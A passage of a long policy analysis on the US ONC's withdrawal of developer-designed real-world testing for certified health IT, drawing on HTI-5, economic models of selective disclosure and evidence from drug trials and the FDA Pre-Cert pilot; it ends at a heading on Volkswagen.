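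Publishing test plans in advance works best against selective reporting, because readers can see which promised results are missing. Omitting a promised result is not always illegal, since the rule required only one measure per criterion in the results report. Hiding a known non-conformity would breach the 30-day reporting duty, and inventing a result could lead to a fraud case. But a developer can still check its logs before writing the plan, see which functions fail most often, and focus the plan on the others.

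## Why did the US government stop asking for the plans?

ONC stopped asking for real-world test plans on 30 June 2025 because a new administration wanted companies to spend less on complying with federal rules. Developers had by then published three rounds of results. ONC did not say in its announcement that those results were uninformative or that letting developers design their own tests had been a mistake. In October 2026 it issued a rule that appears to abolish the plans for good.

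### The notice of June 2025

In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which made it government policy to significantly cut private spending on regulatory compliance. ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, applied the order to real-world testing in its *Real World Testing Condition and Maintenance of Certification Requirements Enforcement Discretion Notice* (2025). It wrote that easing the requirement "would reduce burden and costs for regulated entities". It used enforcement discretion, meaning it left the rule in place but announced that it would not act against certain breaches.

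Developers no longer had to file a plan for the 2026 test year. ONC still expected results from the 2025 tests by March 2026, but only for products certified to the four criteria for programming interfaces, (g)(7) to (g)(10). ONC would not take action against developers who published nothing about patient summaries, prescriptions, quality measures or reports to public health agencies. It also promised not to penalise certification bodies for failing to review documents it no longer expected.

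The notice came halfway through a test year for which developers had already published plans. A developer whose prescription messages had failed unusually often since January could now leave that measure out of its report without penalty from ONC. No such case seems to have come to light, but one would be hard to spot, because a report limited to interfaces looks the same whatever the developer's motive. Prescriptions and summaries are also the exchanges most likely to affect which medicines a patient takes, so the cut removed the part of the testing most closely connected to safety, although even that connection was indirect.

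The Cures Act still requires developers to successfully test their products in real use, as ASTP/ONC acknowledged in the notice, but it does not mention yearly plans. ONC created the plan requirement by regulation, so it could probably remove it the same way.

### From the proposal to the final rule

In December 2025 ONC proposed to make the change permanent as part of HTI-5, a much larger rule that would also remove 34 of ONC's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* and a summary by Drummond Group, a certification body, ONC would end the plans and require full results only for a few interfaces. For the other criteria, developers would report only on newer versions of standards they had chosen to adopt.

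The main interface in this group uses FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that divides a patient's record into small units, such as one prescription or one test result, that an app can request over the web.

*HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reported that ONC had "significantly scaled back" its approach in the final rule, which removed 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 alone. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that ONC also delayed its decisions on information blocking, the practice of deliberately obstructing the flow of patient data.

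This restraint does not seem to have extended to the plans. According to Gayed, the final rule abolishes them and requires results only for "core" interface criteria and for the interfaces that doctors and hospitals use to request an insurer's approval before treatment. Gayed's newsletter relies on other outlets, and it is unclear from its wording whether "core" includes the three older interface criteria that the 2025 notice had kept.

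| Stage | Plans | Results reports |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | Every year, for six groups of criteria | Every year, for the same criteria |
| Notice of June 2025 | None expected for 2026 | For 2025, only the four interface criteria |
| Proposal of December 2025 | Abolished | In full for the FHIR interface and three insurer-approval interfaces |
| Final rule of October 2026, according to Gayed | Abolished | Core interfaces and insurer-approval interfaces |

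On the wording of the 2025 notice alone, developers might owe one last plan, for 2027. The notice excused them only from plans for 2026, and plans for 2027 would be due by 15 December 2026, before most of the final rule takes effect on 28 December. But ONC has little reason to enforce a requirement that is about to end.

Asking for some results but no longer for the plans also removes the main check on selective reporting, because a developer can now look at its logs before deciding what to measure.

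Some of the older functions remain. Pennic reports that ONC decided to keep the existing document format for patient summaries in the programme for several more years. If Gayed's account is right, software must still be able to exchange these summaries, but developers no longer have to publish evidence that it does so in actual use. Every such product must still pass only one test, the laboratory script, which is the kind of test that eClinicalWorks, Greenway and NextGen allegedly rigged.

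### What ONC said about cost and usefulness

ONC's case for HTI-5 as a whole went somewhat beyond cost. In the proposal, ONC promised to remove "duplicative and unnecessary requirements", which would give developers more time for their customers' needs and make it easier for new companies to enter the market. Calling a requirement unnecessary is a judgement about its usefulness, but ONC applied the phrase to a long list of requirements, including recording family health history, and did not present it as a finding about test reports. In the final rule, ONC changed the wording to "burdensome and unnecessary". ONC's web summary, *HTI-5 Final Rule*, justifies the rule mainly by lower compliance costs.

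Another reason was that ONC wanted to rebuild the programme around FHIR interfaces. It wrote that it would "aggressively reduce and remove" older criteria that did not use FHIR, and argued that this would leave room for new products, including AI tools that retrieve data through these interfaces.

This preference, rather than the quality of the tests, probably explains why developers still have to publish results for interfaces. The interface results that MEDITECH and athenahealth published for 2023 were less informative than athenahealth's figures for immunisation messages, which developers no longer have to publish.

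### The savings from dropping the plans

The government puts the savings from the final rule at $1.55 billion. As Pennic explains, this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year from 2027 onwards, forever, at a discount rate of 7 percent. The present value of a constant yearly sum that never ends is the sum divided by the discount rate:

$108.1 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion

The small difference from the official total probably comes from rounding or timing. Over the first five years, the undiscounted savings would be about $540 million, roughly a third of the headline figure.

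The estimate for the proposal was almost the same. Healthcare Innovation's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program* (2025) gives a total of $1.53 billion, including $650 million over five years, or about $130 million a year. Strangely, the total rose slightly even though ONC decided to remove 20 fewer criteria and the yearly savings seem to have fallen. The two totals may come from different calculations.

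Neither total separates real-world testing from the rest of the rule. To get a sense of scale, suppose that 250 developers had to file plans and results, and that ending most of this work accounted for a tenth of the yearly savings. Each developer would then save:

$10.8 million ÷ 250 ≈ $43,000 a year

That is believable for a company that recruits clinics, observes sessions and writes up the results, but it seems high for one that relies on monitoring tools it already has, as MEDITECH does. The true share could be well above or below a tenth, but the test plans certainly don't account for the whole $1.5 billion.

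### Reactions from vendors, certifiers and hospitals

The EHR Association, the vendors' trade group, did not ask for every requirement to be removed. It was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and dropped some proposals it had raised concerns about. Its statement did not mention real-world testing.

Drummond Group described the proposal as "a pruning of legacy requirements" and denied that it was a retreat from interoperability. Drummond makes money from certification, so it has an interest in assuring customers that the certificate still matters. Mondaq's legal analysis, *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability*, describes a lasting move from prescriptive oversight to voluntary adoption of standards. Both descriptions are fair, because ONC still wants data to move between systems and has concentrated its requirements on the technology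 it prefers, but it now asks for much less evidence that the older kinds of exchange work.

Hospitals and doctors objected most strongly to ONC's proposal to remove 13 privacy and security criteria, all of which ONC ultimately kept. According to Gayed, providers argued that they would have to verify these features themselves and that vendors might drop them to save money. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to demand such features in a contract.

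Hospitals and patient-safety groups could have made a similar argument for real-world testing. A small hospital can't easily find out before buying a product whether prescription cancellations sent by the vendor's other customers reach pharmacies. But neither group seems to have publicly defended the plans in a comparable way. This is understandable for the safety groups, since the tests concerned interoperability. The lack of such a defence from hospitals suggests that few relied on the reports, which were nearly useless for comparing products.

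### The standard measures that ONC also cut

ONC also gave up most of its own measures, which belonged to the Insights condition, a separate reporting programme that Congress had ordered. Under an earlier rule, HTI-1, developers would have reported seven measures. ONC's *HTI-1 Key Dates* (2023) set out a gradual start, with developers collecting data for all seven in 2028 and reporting it in July 2029.

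On 29 April 2025, two months before the notice on test plans, ONC limited enforcement to a single measure, the use of FHIR by apps connected to certified software. It then proposed making this limit permanent in HTI-5, according to its own summary. It is less clear whether the final rule adopted that part unchanged.

Common measures would have fixed one of the main weaknesses of the published reports, which was that each developer used its own definitions. A hospital could then have compared how much data each developer's customers exchanged. But the Insights measures mainly tracked how much people used a function, so they would not have replaced a check of content.

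### Model cards for predictive tools

HTI-1 had also required developers to supply what ONC called an AI model card for predictive decision support, which is software that uses a statistical or AI model to advise clinicians, for example by estimating a patient's risk of sepsis. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes the card as covering the tool's intended use, patients and users, its known risks, its training data and inputs, and how the model was externally validated.

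A second duty was risk management. *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet Decision Support Interventions* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, lists eight properties that developers had to analyse: validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. Developers had to publish a summary of this work, review it every year and give ONC the detailed documents on request. Vendors of predictive tools also had to file real-world test plans and results.

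The final rule removes both the cards and the risk-management duty. Pennic adds that the rule also ends certification audits of how developers monitor model drift, the loss of accuracy that can occur when patients or medical practice change after a model is trained.

According to Gayed, ONC did address whether the cards were useful, concluding that it had seen no benefits that justified the cost and that clinicians working under pressure made little use of them. It also noted that the duties fell on a fairly small group of developers. Doctors in an emergency department probably don't stop to read about training data, but a hospital committee deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool has more time and more reason to do so. The duties had also applied for only about a year when ONC proposed to remove them, so it had little time to look for benefits.

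The argument about busy clinicians is weaker still for risk management. A developer can find and correct a model's poor performance in elderly patients whether or not any doctor reads about it. Gayed points out that the FDA's medical device rules and anti-discrimination law still apply, though the FDA oversees only some decision support software.

Under the changes, vendors of predictive tools no longer have to provide most of the evidence that the certification programme required about those tools. Losing the field tests matters least for safety, because they would not have shown whether a tool's predictions were right. The model card and the risk analysis addressed safety much more directly.

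### Failure or cost?

The record mostly supports the view that ONC judged the plans too expensive, without deciding whether they worked. ONC still defended the testing in the HTI-1 rule. The executive order came after that rule and before the 2025 notice. ASTP/ONC cited no analysis of the reports in the notice, and ONC did not point to any new evidence about the tests.

The other cuts also suggest that ONC had not concluded that developers could not be trusted to design their own tests. It first cut the Insights measures, which it had designed itself and would have had good reason to keep if it distrusted developers' tests. It also continued to accept developer-designed results for the interfaces on which it plans to build the rest of the programme, which would be odd if it thought such results were worthless.

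Still, the quality of the reports probably influenced the decision. The privacy criteria survived because hospitals could say what they would lose without them. Few people could have said what they would lose without a count of messages that had no denominator, and an agency looking for costs to cut is likely to start with documents that hardly anyone defends. So the decision is some evidence that the reports had little value to their intended readers. It is much weaker evidence about whether better-designed tests, or the same tests with minimum samples and pass marks, would have been worth their cost.

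To settle that question, ONC would have needed to know how many faults the testing uncovered. Suppose the scheme cost developers $10 million a year and led them to five serious faults. Each discovery then cost $2 million, and abolishing the scheme looks sensible. With 500 such faults, the figure falls to $20,000 each, which is cheap for a fault that might affect prescriptions at hundreds of clinics. The certification bodies had part of the answer because developers reported non-conformities to them, but ONC seems to have stopped asking for the plans without publishing a count.

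## How much can a regulator learn from a test chosen by the party tested?

Nobody can say how much ONC learned from real-world testing without a count of the faults it uncovered. Probability theory can show how much a regulator could learn, and economists have studied what happens when the party tested chooses the test.

A pass is informative if safe products pass more often than unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often:

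likelihood ratio = P(pass | safe) ÷ P(pass | unsafe)

The first term is the share of safe products that pass, and the second is the share of unsafe products that pass. After a pass, the regulator multiplies the odds that the product is safe by this ratio. If 30 percent of products are safe, the odds before the test are 30 to 70, and three different tests would change them as follows:

| Test | Safe products that pass | Unsafe products that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance of safety after a pass |
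|---|---|---|---|---|
| No product can fail | 100% | 100% | 1 | 30% |
| Nearly every product passes | 99% | 97% | 1.02 | 30.4% |
| Most unsafe products fail | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 80% |

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a result "neutral" if it is equally likely whatever the product's quality, as in the first row. TenEleven's plan to count summaries without setting a minimum was a test of this kind, although readers could learn a little from the count itself. In the second row, a failure would be informative because it cuts the chance that the product is safe to 12.5 percent, but only 2.4 percent of products fail.

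The ratio also depends on the question. Suppose the third test measures interoperability, so that 95 percent of products that exchange data properly pass it, along with 10 percent of those that don't. Suppose also that 80 percent of safe products exchange data properly, compared with 70 percent of unsafe ones, and that safety affects the result in no other way. Then:

P(pass | safe) = 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%

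P(pass | unsafe) = 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 10% = 69.5%

78 ÷ 69.5 = 1.12

After a pass, the probability that the product is safe now rises from 30 to about 32 percent. A test can therefore measure interoperability very well and still provide very little evidence about safety.

### A test designed to win approval

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) examines how far one party can sway a rational decision-maker just by choosing what evidence to gather. In its example, a prosecutor designs an investigation to persuade a judge, who knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) replaces the prosecutor and judge with a drug company and the FDA, whose approval the company seeks. The same model can describe a software developer and a regulator.

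Imagine 100 products, each from a different developer. Thirty are safe and 70 are unsafe, but neither the developers nor the regulator know which. The regulator approves a product if it has at least a 50 percent chance of being safe. Without a test, every product has a 30 percent chance, so the regulator rejects them all. With a perfect test, it approves only the 30 safe ones.

The developers can do better with a worse test. They want all 30 safe products to pass, plus as many unsafe ones as possible. The regulator will approve the products that pass as long as at least half of them are safe, so 30 unsafe products can pass too:

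30 ÷ 70 = 3/7 of unsafe products pass

30 + 30 = 60 products approved

30 ÷ 60 = 50% of approved products are safe

The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ (3/7) = 7/3, which is just enough to turn odds of 3 to 7 into even odds. Developers can't get more approvals from any other test. If any more unsafe products passed, the chance that a passing product is safe would fall below 50 percent and the regulator would reject everything. If any safe product failed, the developers would lose an approval and gain nothing.

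Such a test could look ordinary. Suppose each unsafe product has one of seven equally common faults. A test that checks for only four of them will pass every product with one of the other three, which is 3/7 of the unsafe products.

In this model, the regulator knows how the developers designed the test and why, and it still approves 60 products because each approval is reasonable given the evidence. But the test doesn't increase the number of correct decisions. The regulator is right about 70 products, approving 30 safe ones and rejecting 40 unsafe ones. It would also have been right about 70 if it had rejected every product without a test.

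A regulator can get a better test by committing in advance to a stricter standard. The developers will still let through as many unsafe products as the standard allows, but it allows fewer:

| Chance of safety required | Approved, out of 100 | Unsafe among those approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 80% | 37.5 | 7.5 | 92.5 |
| 95% | 31.6 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

This works only if developers believe the regulator would reject a product that is 70 percent likely to be safe, even though the regulator might be tempted to approve it. ONC did not try anything like this, since it set no pass mark for field tests.

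### Known faults, repeated tests and hidden results

These figures rely on the strong assumptions that developers know no more about their products than the regulator does, that they commit to a test before seeing any results, that the regulator knows the test's design, and that developers report the outcome truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is a fair approximation in some settings. Major medical journals, for instance, will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A real-world test plan provided a weaker commitment, because the developer could look at its logs before writing the plan and change its methods during the year.

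If a developer already knows which fault its product has, it can choose four of the other six to test for. All 70 unsafe products then pass along with the 30 safe ones, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1. A regulator that doesn't realise this will approve all 100 products, while one that does will reject them all, which also harms the developers of the safe ones.

Repeating a test has a similar effect when chance influences the result. Suppose safe products always pass and an unsafe product has a 3/7 chance of passing each time, perhaps because the fault shows up only on some days. The developer runs the test several times and reports one pass if it gets one. The chance that an unsafe product passes at least once in *n* runs is:

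1 − (4/7)^n

| Runs | Unsafe products with at least one pass | Products with a pass to report, out of 100 | Actual chance that such a product is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 77 | 39% |
| 3 | 81% | 87 | 35% |
| 5 | 94% | 96 | 31% |

With five runs, the test is almost worthless, even though each report describes a real pass.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a developer gains nothing by hiding a bad result if the regulator knows which test the developer ran and can verify any result the developer reports, because the regulator treats a missing result as a failure. This is the theoretical reason for publishing plans in advance. Publishing them can block some of the four routes to an uninformative pass, but it can't stop the developer from choosing an easy test.

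A developer's silence is harder to interpret when the regulator doesn't know whether that developer ran a test. If half of the 100 developers ran a perfect test and published only passes, about 15 would report a pass and 85 would publish nothing. Those 85 would include about 35 that failed the test and 50 that didn't run it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other way of communicating with a rational regulator gains a developer more than committing to its best test and reporting the result truthfully. In the example, the developer can get at most 60 approvals on average this way. It can get more by repeating tests or hiding results only if the regulator doesn't account for this. Developers therefore have some reason to want a system that makes their reports believable, though each would prefer to be exempt from it.

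### How scepticism can force disclosure

A developer's private knowledge can also work in the regulator's favour. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may say as little as it likes but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the seller claims "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

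Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it. If the buyer can tell that something is missing, the buyer assumes the worst about it, and the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

With several sellers, disclosure can spread from the best to the worst, which economists call unravelling. Suppose four vendors deliver 99, 97, 95 and 93 percent of their customers' summaries, and hospitals know these four rates but not which vendor has which. If nobody publishes a rate, hospitals assume the average, 96 percent, so the two best vendors gain by publishing. Hospitals then expect 94 percent from the two silent vendors, so the one with 95 percent publishes too. Only the worst vendor is still silent, and hospitals can infer that its rate is 93 percent.

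By the same reasoning, the outcome for the 100 products changes if developers know whether their own products are safe. A developer with a safe product can choose a test for all seven faults, confident of passing. The regulator can then treat any easier test as a sign of a fault and reject the product. It approves 30 products, all of them safe. When developers didn't know whether their products were safe, they could win approval for 60 with an incomplete test.

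The crucial assumption is that somebody counts an easy test against the developer who chose it. In the US field tests, hospitals would have avoided vendors that published counts without failure rates, and the better vendors would have rushed to publish their failure rates. A few vendors did publish useful figures, such as athenahealth's breakdown of immunisation errors, but there is little sign that competitors felt obliged to do the same.

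### When nobody acts on the gaps

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews why unravelling often fails in practice. The basic unravelling result assumes, among other things, that disclosure costs nothing, sellers know their own quality, buyers know the range of quality available, and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. If enough buyers ignore the information, cannot understand it, or assume silent sellers are good, a low-quality seller can safely disclose nothing. Patients, for example, may keep believing their hospital is above average even when it publishes no score.

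Inattention is probably the most relevant problem for real-world testing. The muted reaction to the reports' abolition suggests that hardly any hospital read them. If so, a vendor lost nothing by publishing a vague one. A regulator could have questioned the reports when buyers did not, but the certification bodies checked only that the documents were complete.

The seller also has to benefit from disclosure. Dranove and Jin mention teaching hospitals that were reluctant to accept public report cards, in some cases because they were already full or could not raise their prices. A similar problem arises when customers can't easily switch. Replacing a hospital's record system means moving years of data and retraining staff, so a hospital is unlikely to do it over a disappointing figure for delivered summaries. A report, good or bad, therefore makes little difference to a vendor that depends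 mainly on existing customers. Buyers' scepticism matters more when they are choosing a new system.

Forcing sellers to disclose everything can solve some of these problems but create others. Dranove and Jin describe research showing that sellers may collect less information if it is costly to acquire and they must publish it. A drug company might run fewer studies of side effects, for example. ONC's 30-day duty to report non-conformities created a similar incentive not to look for them. Mandatory disclosure of one kind of quality can also lead companies to spend less on other kinds. In principle, a rule that made vendors compete on interoperability could lead them to spend less on making ordering screens safer, though nobody seems to have shown that this happened.

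Readers also need to know enough about a test to be sceptical of it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that if an AI company publishes nothing about a review carried out inside the company, outsiders cannot judge the review's scope, quality or conclusions. The company then faces no public pressure to fix serious problems.

### Choosing which results to show

Developers can also select among honest results. Report space and readers' patience are limited, so a vendor with data from 50 clinics may describe only five. In Milgrom's analysis of this case, the buyer can absorb only a few pieces of data, so the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

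A regulator doesn't always learn more from five random clinics than from the best five. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compared the highest results from a larger sample with the same number of random ones. A University of Copenhagen news item about the paper, *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*, gives the example of an examiner who can either ask questions at random or let the candidate pick favourites from a longer list.

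How much a regulator can learn depends on how the results vary. Suppose a product's scores at different clinics follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. A randomly chosen clinic gives an unbiased estimate of the product's average, but it will typically be off by about 10 points. The best of ten clinics scores 85.4 on average, which is 15.4 points too high, but this top score varies less from one set of ten clinics to another, with a standard deviation of 5.9. A regulator that knows it is seeing the best of ten can subtract 15.4 points and get a more accurate estimate than a random clinic would give.

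For pass/fail tests, the effect of reporting only the best run depends on how often safe and unsafe products pass. In the earlier example, safe products always passed and unsafe ones sometimes did, so reporting the best of three runs made the test less informative. If safe products instead pass 40 percent of the time and unsafe ones never pass, a pass proves that the product is safe, however many attempts the developer made. Allowing three attempts then raises the share of safe products that can be proven safe from 40 to 78 percent.

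Di Tillio and his co-authors state the general condition in terms of the reverse hazard rate, which is the probability density at a given score divided by the probability of that score or a lower one. Selection always helps the decision-maker if better quality raises this rate proportionally more at high scores than at low ones, and always does harm if the proportional increase is smaller at high scores.

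The regulator also has to know how much data the developer selected from. Otherwise it can't tell whether a score of 85 is typical of an excellent product or the best of ten scores from an ordinary one. ONC recommended that developers explain their choice of sites, but a vendor could describe its two test clinics accurately without saying how many others it had looked at.

### Who should decide when there is enough evidence

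Testing costs money, which changes the argument about who should control it. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a drug company that pays for research as it goes along, with the results public as they arrive. The company profits from approval whether or not the drug is good. The economists compare three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who decides how much evidence is enough |
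|---|---|
| Company authority | The company stops when it likes and makes one take-it-or-leave-it request |
| No commitment | The regulator can keep asking for more |
| Regulator commitment | The regulator fixes a standard before research starts |

If research is free and delay does no harm, company authority leads to the same outcome as Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, in which the regulator never rejects a good drug but approves too many harmful ones. If the regulator instead commits to a standard, it makes neither mistake.

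Once research is expensive enough, or delay harmful enough, the ranking largely reverses. A company may give up on a good drug after disappointing early results because further research costs too much. The regulator makes this worse by demanding a lot of evidence that it doesn't pay for. Letting the company decide when to stop encourages it to continue after bad news and speeds up approval after good news. This lets some harmful drugs through but loses fewer good ones.

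Henry and Ottaviani also find that a fixed standard is better for both sides than open-ended demands. The regulator's best fixed standard is more lenient than the one it would set case by case, because the company does more research when the target is within reach.

Economic theory comes closest to supporting ONC's approach here, but the support is limited. The economists' measure of welfare adds the company's profits to the benefits for patients, so an agency that cares only about patients might prefer a stricter arrangement. They also assume that the company has no private knowledge when research begins, which is unrealistic for a vendor with several years of error logs. Even under company authority, the regulator reviews the evidence and can say no, whereas ONC made no such decision about field test results.

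A large vendor can query its logs for millions of messages fairly easily, so the burden of testing is a poor reason to let it choose a weak measure. It is a better reason for a small vendor, which might need years to collect a large enough sample.

### What developers know that outsiders don't

An outside tester usually has to guess where a product is weak. The developer has customer complaints, error logs and engineers who know which parts of the code they wrote in a hurry. ONC appealed to a similar advantage when it argued that developers were best placed to choose methods suited to their customers.

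Such knowledge can be valuable. In a variation of the example, two of the seven faults account for 80 percent of the unsafe products. Developers know from experience which two, but an outsider does not.

| Who chooses the checks | Faults checked | Unsafe products that pass, out of 70 | Chance that a passing product is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, at random | Any 2 | 50 on average | about 38% |
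| Developer looking for faults | The 2 common ones | 14 | 68% |
| Developer avoiding faults | The 5 rare ones | 56 | 35% |

The developer looking for faults catches 56 unsafe products, while the outsider, running the same number of checks, catches about 20. The developer trying to avoid finding faults runs more than twice as many checks and catches only 14. Someone who just counted the checks would probably think this last test was the most thorough.

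The fraud cases suggest that this kind of knowledge is common inside companies. For instance, anyone at eClinicalWorks who knew about the alleged hardcoding could have designed a test in minutes to expose it.

Developers often have good reasons to run such tests for their own use, since an undiscovered fault can lead to support calls, lost customers and lawsuits. A developer may therefore already have the most informative test of its product, but it has much less reason to put that test in a plan that its competitors and customers can read.

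## How have maker-designed tests fared for medicines and cars?

Drug companies know their products' weaknesses at least as well as software vendors do, but they have a much harder time hiding a bad test result from the regulator. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States designs and pays for the clinical trials, and usually runs them. According to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), it must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to win approval. The FDA also receives each trial's protocol, which sets out the method and the main outcome, before the trial begins, so the company can't easily switch to a different outcome afterwards.

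### Antidepressant trials as filed and as published

In a typical antidepressant trial, the company randomly assigns patients to the drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who gets which. The company has a lot of freedom because it picks the dose, the kind of patient and the main outcome. But since assignment is random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. The FDA's reviewers then judge for themselves whether the trial succeeded on its planned outcome.

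In 2008 Turner and other researchers used these FDA reviews to check what doctors could read in medical journals about 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The figures below come from *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review article that summarises their results.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
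| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 successes in 51 trials (94 percent), while the FDA saw 38 in 74 (51 percent). The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective, with an average benefit over placebo of 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data.

Journals later became more reliable, though not completely. Turner and colleagues repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies accurately published all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 unsuccessful ones, or 47 percent, up from 11 percent for the older drugs. The exaggeration of the average benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. The sample is small and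 covers a single class of drugs, so other medicines may differ.

One of the four drugs, vilazodone, shows how much depends on seeing every trial. Its makers ran seven trials, of which two succeeded. They published those two and none of the five failures. Suppose a drug has no effect, and each trial has a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly finding a benefit. The chance of two successes in two trials is:

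0.025² ≈ 0.06%

The chance of at least two successes in seven trials is:

1 − 0.975^7 − 7 × 0.025 × 0.975^6 ≈ 1.2%

Someone who knew only about the two published trials would therefore have underestimated the risk of a fluke almost twentyfold. The FDA could still reasonably approve the drug, since 1.2 percent is a small chance and the failed trials had mostly tested doses other than the 40 milligrams used in both successful ones. But the FDA had seen all seven results when it decided.

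Companies also changed the analysis. Two trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, each failed. The published article combined them and used a different statistical method for patients who had dropped out, which produced a significant result. When Turner and colleagues combined the trials using the planned method, the benefit was 0.10 standard deviations and could easily have been due to chance. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* covers 105 antidepressant trials. It found ten negative trials that were reported as positive because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped main and secondary ones, which nobody could have established without the FDA's reviews.

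Public registration of trials aims to give other readers some of the same protection. Editors of leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and Congress required registration of many trials in 2007. Turner and colleagues think these rules contributed greatly to the improvement, although lawsuits and bad publicity may have had the same effect. Enforcement has been weak. Journals still publish many unregistered trials, and the government has left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected.

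All these figures concern whether the drugs work. The evidence on safety is more limited, but the same research group earlier found that articles on the older drugs often reported serious side effects incompletely or in ways that did not match the FDA's information.

### Trials that favour their sponsor

A company that files every result can still design trials that are likely to favour its drug. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64 percent of sponsored ones would. The review had only four papers on harms, too few to tell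 whether sponsorship made a difference.

Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment), so poor technique doesn't explain the gap. A company may instead be comparing its drug with a weak rival or a badly chosen dose. It may also be paying for large trials only when a drug already looks promising, which would produce more successes without any bias. Cochrane concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable results, which is slightly more than a comparison of different studies of different products can show. But sponsored studies also showed less agreement between their results and their conclusions, which a company's skill at picking good drugs can't explain.

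Publishing the protocol doesn't seem to make trials much less likely to favour their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. The rate was 90 percent for industry-sponsored trials with a full public protocol and 84 percent for those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors probably cite successful trials more often, so these percentages overstate the success rate of trials in general. Still, the pattern fits the theory of test choice, in which a developer can choose an easy test even if the plan is published, though publication lets others see that the test is easy.

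### Pre-Cert, a pilot based on trusted developers

The FDA also oversees software that counts as a medical device, such as an app that analyses heart rhythms. In July 2017 it began testing an approach called precertification, or Pre-Cert, which would have examined the developer more and each product less. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022) describes how the agency would first assess whether a company had a culture of quality. Companies that did well would get a shorter review of each new product and would then monitor its performance in use through data such as complaints, defects and withdrawn updates.

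Applied Clinical Trials reported that more than 100 companies applied and the FDA chose nine, including Apple and Fitbit. It stopped at nine because a federal paperwork law requires special approval before an agency asks ten or more parties the same questions.

The FDA planned to compare the new approach with the old one before relying on it. Staff re-examined past applications using a summary of the company's appraisal in place of some of the usual software documents. For new products, they were to compare the ordinary review with a mock application based on the appraisal. The ordinary review determined whether the product could go on sale.

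The pilot produced little data. The FDA could apply it formally only to products on one approval route, and few products from the nine companies qualified. The agency also couldn't require companies to provide more than they already had to by law. They volunteered much more, but in such different forms that the agency had trouble developing a consistent method. The agency identified 250 indicators and metrics. The early appraisals also lacked preset criteria, so their results were too vague to support a decision on a product.

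In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot, calling the approach "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities". It also found that a company appraisal couldn't replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products. Even for low-risk products, the agency couldn't yet say when an appraisal alone would be enough.

Because of the legal obstacles and small sample, the pilot is weak evidence about whether developers' field data can be trusted. It is better evidence that a regulator can't infer the quality of a product from the quality of its maker. A company with excellent engineers may still sell an app that misses a dangerous heart rhythm, and only a test of that app would show it. In the appraisals, the FDA learned more from a company's performance data than from its written procedures.

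### Volkswagen and the road test

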